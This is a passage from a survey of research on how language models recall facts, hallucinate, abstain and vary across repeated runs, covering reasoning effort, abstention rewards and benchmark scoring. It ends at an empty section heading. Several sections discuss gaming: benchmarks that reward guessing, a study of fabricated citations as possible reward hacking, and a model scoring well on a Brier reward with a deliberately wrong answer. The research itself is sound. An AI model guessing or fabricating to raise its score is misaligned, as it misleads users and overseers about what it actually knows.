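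More thinking rarely produced a steady rise in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on either benchmark. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which gained 6 and 8 points on SimpleQA when their thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because at the lower limit they often had to answer before they had finished thinking. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

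Wrong answers often became more common with more thinking. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for the small open model gpt-oss-20b between low and high effort. Most of the new wrong answers were to questions the model had declined at low effort, including 95% of them for gpt-oss-20b. Two models gave fewer wrong answers after more thinking, mainly because they declined more questions.

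In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, an AI society. At low reasoning effort, it considered several possible years and then said it didn't know. At high effort, it kept returning to 2005, claimed to remember a CV and a list of fellows that supported the date, and wrongly answered 2005.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, and report that the eventual wrong answer appears proportionally earlier in longer traces. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Because gpt-oss-20b's high-effort traces were more than eight times as long on average, 17% of a long trace is probably more text than 46% of a short one. At high effort, the model seems to have written more before reaching its wrong answer, and then spent much longer repeating it.

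Li and colleagues found that raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score on GPQA, which tests reasoning, by more than ten points. On SimpleQA, which tests recall, its accuracy barely changed and it gave more wrong answers.

### No thinking, some thinking and more thinking

Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, whereas the main experiments of Zhao and colleagues compared more thinking with less. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also tested six models with no thinking or almost none. The table gives their SimpleQA results. Its last two columns show the share of attempted questions that each model answered correctly.

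| Model | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, some thinking | Correct when attempted, no thinking | Correct when attempted, some thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8% | 9% |

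A little thinking, 477 tokens on average, doubled GPT-5's accuracy and made the answers it chose to give much more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost ten points of accuracy, but largely by attempting more questions, since its answers were hardly more reliable than before. It had only 256 tokens to think with, so this result understates what longer thinking could do. Claude Sonnet 4's gain is small enough to be due to chance. The two small Qwen models gained no accuracy, probably because they had stored few of these facts.

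For the models that benefit from thinking first, most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few hundred tokens. Later tokens add little and can lead a model to answer when it should abstain. The filler experiment fits this pattern, since the benefit of filler also reached a limit.

The number of tries explains another part of the disagreement. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The chance of at least one right answer in 100 tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or over 99.99%, but a majority vote among those answers would almost always choose the wrong one. A rise in pass@100 shows that the model is more likely to produce the right answer at least once in 100 tries. The user still has to identify which answer is right.

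Voting does little to improve factual accuracy in practice. When Zhao and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers, accuracy barely changed for most models, and the largest gain was 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of wrong answers fell for every model, by more than 15 points for two of them, again mainly because the most common answer was often "I don't know".

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no amount of thinking can supply a fact that is missing from the weights. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and let I be the amount of information about the correct one that the trained model contains. Then

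chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a question about a person's birthday, m is about 365. A model with no information about it (I = 0) must be wrong at least 88% of the time, and plain guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The formula does not include the length of the trace. The limit on accuracy is high when the weights contain the fact, so the proof does not rule out that thinking helps a model retrieve what it has stored.

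A later test, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), included newer models and asked for lists of three to ten items, such as the songs by one artist that received a certain nomination. Thinking improved factual accuracy in every model tested with and without it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, but the models that used the most extra tokens did not gain the most. These results match both earlier findings.

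Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also gave the models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Scores rose sharply, and they concluded that recall was the main obstacle. But the page would help a model that had never stored the facts just as much as one that couldn't recall them, so this experiment can't separate the two causes.

### Training models to retrieve better

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, so their reasoning traces may not be the best ones for recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first tried adding "think step-by-step" to the question. This raised the scores of four reasoning models on two sets of general-knowledge questions by an average of 0.8 points. GPT-5.2's score on one of the sets, TriviaQA, rose from 90.8% to 91.5%. With the same instruction, the other three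 models scored slightly lower on mathematics, which Ma and Hewitt take as a sign that these models already reason well in mathematics. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, because its mathematics score rose by 1.2 points.

Training had a larger effect. Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers without restricting the reasoning before them. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. On a stricter measure, which requires answers to match the key exactly, its TriviaQA score rose by 27 points. Much of that larger gain must come from learning to phrase answers the way the key does.

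The traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and didn't look better reasoned. Where the trained model fixed an error, it often just produced the right answer sooner. The training may therefore have improved recall more than the thinking that precedes it.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility by training three small models to answer without thinking. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions, so the models couldn't have learned the answers during training. Accuracy still rose by about 27% in relative terms. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46%, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B went from 35% to 50%.

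To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions that the models had failed, training corrected the answers to about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and only 6% to 13% of those with none. After training, one or two tries often did as well as 16 or 32 tries before it, but with 256 tries the original models usually caught up. Training had mostly turned answers that the models already gave occasionally into their first choice.

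In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write out linking facts before answering. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.5% with this training and 52.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the advantage for the newer Qwen3-8B was only about one point. The models received some retrieved facts with each question, so these scores don't measure recall from memory alone.

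Training of this kind has so far failed to help models recall harder facts. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b went from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. The three models in Yang and colleagues' study stayed between about 4% and 5%, and two of them got slightly worse. Models of this size probably never stored most of the facts tested in SimpleQA.

### Does this apply to specialist science?

Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on nine broad topics. The answers are mostly things like people, places, dates and organisations. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and other websites repeat much of its content, so even the least visited fifth of its pages may be better represented in training data than a binding constant that appears once, in a supplementary table. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold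 outside Wikipedia.

GPT-5's scores suggest that the warning is justified. With thinking, it recalled 84% of the Wikipedia facts, where recalling a fact meant passing four separate tests. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39%, even though each question there is asked in only one form. The AA-Omniscience facts must be much harder to retrieve, or GPT-5 must have stored far fewer of them. The figure of 95% stored therefore can't be assumed to hold for those facts, or for the facts that a working chemist or geneticist might ask for.

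Thinking could be more useful in specialist science, where many facts are less arbitrary than those in the proof by Zhao and colleagues. That proof concerns facts such as birthdays, where knowing one doesn't help you work out another. But a chemist can estimate a boiling point from those of similar compounds, and a biologist can often guess a protein's function from its family. A model could do the same, and would then reach some answers it had never stored. In the Wikipedia test, most models did this for 1% of the facts or fewer, but those facts were chosen to be hard to guess.

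The same method would work on textbooks and research papers. A researcher could cut off a passage just before a measured value or a gene's name and check whether the model can complete it. If it can, a few hundred tokens of thinking may be enough for it to recall the fact when asked directly. Calderon and colleagues say that testing one frontier model on their full question set costs about $500.

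## Why models answer when they do not know

Thinking can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one the model never learned. In that case, the model often answers anyway instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

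"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the problem to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the paper proves that this leads to some false statements even if the text contains none. Post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant, could teach it to abstain instead. The paper argues that post-training often doesn't do this, because developers judge models by benchmarks on which guessing scores better than admitting ignorance.

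### Recognising a valid answer and producing one

The proof links producing valid text to judging whether a given text is valid. A pretrained model that often fails at judging must also produce many errors.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. Assume that the training data contain only valid texts. Half the items in the judging test are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. It counts as judging a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

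rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgements) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold with the share of the training distribution those texts make up.

The factor of two can be explained by considering each kind of misjudgement. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the test draws it with probability 1/(2|E|). Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the rate of errors produced as to the rate of misjudgements. If the model rejects a valid text, it has given that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. When δ is small, the model puts about as much probability below this threshold as the training data do. Valid texts below the threshold can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

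The bound is nearly tight for a birthday that never appears in the training data. If we ignore abstention, a model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the test items. With δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and a random guess is also wrong about 99.7% of the time.

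The bound is useful only when δ is small and there are many more wrong answers than right ones, which excludes true-or-false questions. Pretraining reduces δ, because a model that puts too much or too little probability above the threshold could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. "Calibration" here refers to the probabilities of texts, not to whether a model that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time.

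A finished product doesn't have to keep δ small. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound applies to models that have only been pretrained.

### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern, the proof gives a rate that depends on the training data. Suppose each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, as with birthdays. The training data contain N examples, some of which may be abstentions. Let s be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

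rate of errors produced ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower. With a billion examples and δ = 0, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, leaving 19%. With a million examples, the term in N alone subtracts almost 12 points, leaving less than 8%.

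The rate s matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from the data. If 20 of 100 birthday mentions are about people who appear only once, the next mention has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the data will give birthdays for people missing from it about as often as new text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

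A model need not forget the facts it saw once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient, calibrated learner can keep its error rate to about s by memorising every example and guessing on the rest. This rate assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data, so a test of obscure questions can produce a much higher error rate.

### Facts and rules

A person who has learned long multiplication can multiply any of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. Recording 810,000 random birthdays takes about 6.9 million bits, because no rule can shorten the list. In learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the complexity of the pattern. A model can learn spelling or grammar from a sample of text and apply it to new sentences, but it can learn an arbitrary fact only if that fact appears in its training data.

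Many science benchmark questions, like multiplication problems, can be answered by applying a rule. A model that knows the gas law can calculate the pressure in a container that no text has described, but no law predicts which strain of bacteria a particular laboratory used. Facts that an expert could estimate, such as boiling points, lie in between, and the theory of arbitrary facts fits them less well. An earlier version of the theory, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assumed that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, but a small organic molecule is more likely to boil at 80°C than at 800°C. According to *Innovation* (2026), the same work also gives a weaker condition, which lets the probabilities differ from the average by up to a fixed factor.

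A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one can be worked out by a rule. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one. Reasoning helped because the prompt contained everything needed to find the answer, whereas a question about someone's birthday doesn't contain the information needed to work out the date.

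### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. A penalty of one point sets the threshold at one half, three points at three quarters, and nine points at 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of two for the three-quarters threshold, but its own formula gives three.) A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering under a one-point penalty and loses 0.6 under a three-point penalty.

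Most major benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, but one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination.

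When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model can score higher than another despite making many more errors. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) quotes SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models from the GPT-5 system card, the testing report published with GPT-5. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy by two percentage points, but if each correct answer earns one point, deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order.

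Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard that a developer can add in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the paper published in *Nature*. Each of four frontier models answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results as shares of all questions. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the published score that deducts one point per wrong answer.

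| Model | Correct, without safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Most users would accept that tradeoff, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models.

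Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric, so that the model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Without the safeguard, stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With open rubrics, the safeguard also improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero, where they changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

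### How well the theory holds up

Published references are a difficult case for the theory. Authors, journals and databases repeat a paper's title many times, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks store such titles less well than a database does. That may be right, and the general bound allows for it, but then the share of facts seen only once no longer predicts how often a model will hallucinate, which is the theory's most testable prediction. They say follow-up experiments largely confirm this prediction for other arbitrary facts.

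The argument about incentives has less direct support. It proves that guessing raises accuracy scores, but not that the pursuit of high scores made today's models guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a related idea on open models saved at different stages of training, using 900 questions about law, medicine and other sciences, some of which had no real source to cite. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models, but not in the base models.

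Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting. That did not happen in the original twelve models or when three more were added. Post-training may simply teach models to follow instructions, so a model asked for references supplies them. This simpler explanation fits the results about as well. As Naboulsi points out, only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward is the cause.

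In the open-rubric results, all four frontier models scored below zero without the safeguard when told that each error would lose them three or nine points. A model that could judge its chances of being right and apply the stated rule would never have a negative expected score, since it could always abstain. Stating the rule therefore isn't enough to make models abstain when they should. The models may have misjudged their chances, or kept a habit of answering learned under different rules. Only the second explanation supports the argument about incentives.

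Some developers have evidently resisted the incentive to build models that guess, since Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4% on AA-Omniscience. This shows that a frontier model can abstain reliably while most benchmarks still reward guessing. The result is compatible with the argument of Kalai and colleagues, who describe a pressure on developers, and AA-Omniscience itself penalises errors.

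Kalai and colleagues concede that good behaviour under an open rubric may not carry over to ordinary conversations, because users seldom say how sure they want a model to be. Their three categories (right, wrong and abstained) also leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess 1985", which can be more useful than a bare date or a refusal.

### Reasoning models before and after training

OpenAI's results from April 2025 made many people suspect that reasoning training causes hallucination. The system card for o3 and o4-mini reports hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed o3's higher rate to the model making more claims overall, both true and false. All three are reasoning models, so comparing them can't show what effect reasoning training has.

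Slightly earlier and later results point the other way. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the earliest of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer SimpleQA questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. The GPT-5 system card later reported that wrong answers fell from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six pairs of models with and without reasoning training. The reasoning versions did much worse on three tests of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53% of the questions truthfully, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, answered 45% truthfully. Qwen2.5-7B scored 37%, but a version trained on R1's reasoning traces scored 7%.

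That version was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. It is one of the "distilled" models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's traces and appear in four of the six pairs. Their results can't show that reinforcement learning causes hallucination. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, beat GPT-4o on all three tests in the same paper's results table.

Some scores are also too low to be explained by factual errors alone. On HaluEval, the model must pick the correct one of two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The distilled Qwen model scored 12%, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, scored 30%. Many of their replies probably contained no valid choice, which is a different fault from choosing the wrong answer.

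Li and Ng propose three causes, all of which come from rewarding only a correct final answer:

- **Unstable updates.** If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, 99 tries give it nothing to learn from and one gives it a large push. Li and Ng describe the variance as extremely high in such cases. It is high only relative to the average push, since the variance itself is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.
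- **Randomness.** To find answers that earn a reward, the model has to keep trying varied ones, and this makes false statements more likely.
- **Confident errors.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training has no signal with which to correct it.

The last of these better explains why an error survives training than why training would create new ones. The formula for guessing suggests a simpler cause. A reward of one for a right answer and zero for anything else is the scoring rule with c = 0, so it gives a model no reason to abstain.

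Their remedy is to reward each sentence of a trace as well as the final answer. A separate program compares each sentence with supplied evidence, such as Wikipedia passages, and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training then reinforces true sentences and discourages false ones, whether or not the final answer is correct. After training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 36% to 76% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its HaluEval score rose from 48% to 83%. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 71%, so the training probably also taught the smaller model how to handle the kind of question HaluEval uses.

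Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that the effect depends on the training recipe. Many developers first train a model to imitate worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. Others use only one of the two steps. The table shows accuracy for some of the pairs:

| Recipe | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
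| Both steps | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both steps | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.1 8B and its R1-distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
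| Imitation only | Llama 3.3 70B and its R1-distilled version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

DeepMath-Zero's drop in accuracy on TriviaQA probably doesn't mean that training erased its facts. Yao and colleagues measured how far training moved the weights of four models, and DeepMath-Zero's moved least, about a three-hundredth as far as those of a GLM model that gained accuracy. Some of its errors came from the form of its replies. In 15% of its wrong TriviaQA answers, the reasoning trace repeated itself, and in 4% the final answer contradicted the trace. A distilled Qwen model also contradicted its trace when asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers. The trace settled on Freddie Keppard, the expected answer, but the final answer was Fred Hager.

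These comparisons use released models, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, so the recipes also differ in developer, data and model size. The Qwen3-32B comparison switches thinking on and off in one trained model, so it tests the effect of thinking rather than of training. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of hallucination, because a model that learned to abstain would score lower.

The two studies have conflicting results for the only pair of models they both tested, R1 and V3. Li and Ng found R1 less truthful than V3 on all three of their tests, by 8 to 19 points, while Yao and colleagues found it more accurate on both of theirs. R1 may recall more facts and still be easier to mislead with a common misconception or a plausible false answer. Neither study supports a general rule that reasoning training makes models hallucinate more.

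### Training models to abstain

If the reward encourages guessing, developers can change it. A common design gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this sets the same threshold for every question, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty for a wrong answer adjustable and suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

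*KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with such rewards quickly learn to abstain at the expense of accuracy, often on every question. This happens because a popular training method samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers and abstains twice. The average reward is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstentions, which score zero. Once all eight replies are abstentions, none is above average, and the model stops learning.

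A model that abstains too early also gives up facts it could have learned to recall. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning corrected about half of the failed questions that the model had answered correctly in about one in ten attempts before training. A one-point penalty for wrong answers would have favoured abstaining on all of them. Training for recall and training for abstention conflict on these questions, so *TIAR* varies the reward for abstaining with the model's success rate on each question.

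*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposals of Kalai and colleagues. Its fix resembles a method that rewards correct answers and also scores the model's reported confidence with the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that reports 70% loses 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, and over many questions it loses least by reporting its true chance of being right. The reward for correctness has to carry more weight than the Brier score. Otherwise a model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which has a perfect Brier score.

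When training a model to abstain works, it can reduce accuracy only slightly, and prompting can partly reverse the loss. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with the ordinary prompt. It answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and it left the rest unanswered. When they told it that abstaining would earn no credit, it answered almost everything, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had been abstaining on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. With the same instruction, o4-mini scored 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had looked less accurate than o4-mini only because it guessed less.

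A test in microbiology shows how widely models differ when they are allowed to abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names and asked them to say how well known each species was, or to answer "NA" if it was unknown. The small model gpt-5-nano wrongly accepted 0.5% of the names, GPT-5 accepted 2.5%, and Llama 3.2 3B, also a small model, accepted 92%.

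GPT-5's result is far better than its 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, where it could also abstain. An invented name may be easy to reject because it matches nothing in the training data. But when a question asks for an unknown detail of a real species, drug or court case, the names are familiar, and the model has to detect that it lacks one particular fact about an otherwise familiar subject.

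## Whether models are right every time

A benchmark score is usually an average over questions, so it doesn't show whether a model would answer the same questions correctly if asked again. Suppose two models each average 90% on the same ten questions. One answers the same nine correctly on every try and always misses the tenth. The other has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, so its mistakes can fall on different questions each time. A user who knows which question the first model misses can rely on its other nine answers, but any answer from the second could be wrong.

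The measure **pass^k** is the chance that all k sampled answers to a question are correct, averaged over the questions. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the value for one question is p^k. Suppose a steady model always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always misses the rest, while an erratic model has a 90% chance of success on every question. Over four tries, the steady model scores 90% and the erratic model scores 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The erratic model scores higher on pass@4, which requires only one success.

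These two models are the extreme cases. For any model with average accuracy A,

A^k ≤ pass^k ≤ A

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so its pass^4, the share of questions it would answer correctly in all of four attempts, is between 86% and 96%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67% on AA-Omniscience, so its pass^4 there could be anywhere from 20% to 67%, and repeated runs would add much more information.

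Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of tries. If a model answers a question correctly in c of n tries, the standard estimate, which *WRIT* (2026) sets out, is the number of ways to choose k tries from the c correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With five correct answers out of six and k = 4, that is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

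Whether a model passes also depends on how many correct answers the standard requires. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) asked each GPQA Diamond question 100 times, and its strictest standard required all 100 answers to be correct. A model with a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try would fail that standard about 95% of the time but almost always meet the looser standard of 90 correct answers.

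Weaker models tend to be more erratic. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) had AI agents attempt each of 467 multi-step software tasks five times. The models scored between 85% and 92% when one success in five was enough, but between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to succeed (pass^5). The leading models' pass^5 scores were only 2 to 4 points below their average scores, while the small model gpt-5.4-mini's was 26 points below.

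### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that tests whether models are right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Images are used in 79 of the families, and the other 57 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

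The main score, family pass^4, combines repeated runs with variations. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. DeepMind sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. If DeepMind used the standard estimate, one wrong answer among a family's 24 would reduce the credit for that family to a third.

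The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on single tries, and all five solved every family of prompts at least once. When they had to succeed every time, they averaged 85.8%. (Rojas gives 85.6%, apparently a misprint.) GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on single tries. If its errors had been spread randomly, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%, which means that most of its errors fell in roughly ten families. Astra is therefore closer to the steady model than to the erratic one.

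DeepMind's selection of prompts makes models look less reliable than they would be on everyday tasks. An original prompt qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. According to Faisal, human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the top models. Nobody asked the raters the same questions repeatedly, but if their mistakes were random, they would have only about a 21% chance of answering correctly 16 times in a row.

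The exam provides almost no evidence about whether models know scientific facts. Its rules exclude questions that need specialist knowledge, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounts for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts coffee mugs may still recall melting points correctly, and the reverse is also possible.

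### Repeated runs of science questions

The closest test on science questions, Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), uses older models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. It analysed answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who put each of their assigned questions to a model 50 times at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. For each GPQA question, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, compared with about 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and 76% for the smallest model, nano.

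*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested whether newer models would reject 30 solvable engineering problems that had been altered to have no valid solution. In three runs, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28. Opus 5 averaged 87%, but its pass^3, the share of problems it rejected in all three runs, can be no higher than 77%. Sonnet 5.5's pass^3 must be between 83% and 93%. Opus 5 later did worse by a margin larger than the spread of those three runs, and the data can't show whether Anthropic had changed the model or its answers vary more than they did in those runs.

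Claude Opus 5 also had the best pass^3 in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), at 78.8%. The 17 tasks involved writing code for finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate how structures and materials behave. Both studies test problem-solving, so neither shows how consistently a model recalls facts.

Run-to-run variation also affects comparisons between methods. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested whether instructions written for a particular scientific profession improve a model's answers. On 280 questions from SuperGPQA, another graduate-level test, the instructions changed the score by +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points in three runs. Someone who stopped after one run could have reported an improvement that the next run did not reproduce.

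Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation completely. Small numerical differences in the calculation can change which token ranks highest. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), researchers ran small open models twice on school mathematics questions with greedy decoding and identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The changes nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy hardly moved.

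Early chatbots were much less consistent. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) tested four of them ten times each on a Japanese dietitians' licensing exam. The chatbot with the most correct answers overall, a version of Microsoft's Bing, got only about 10% of the questions right all ten times.

### Reordered options, paraphrases and changed numbers

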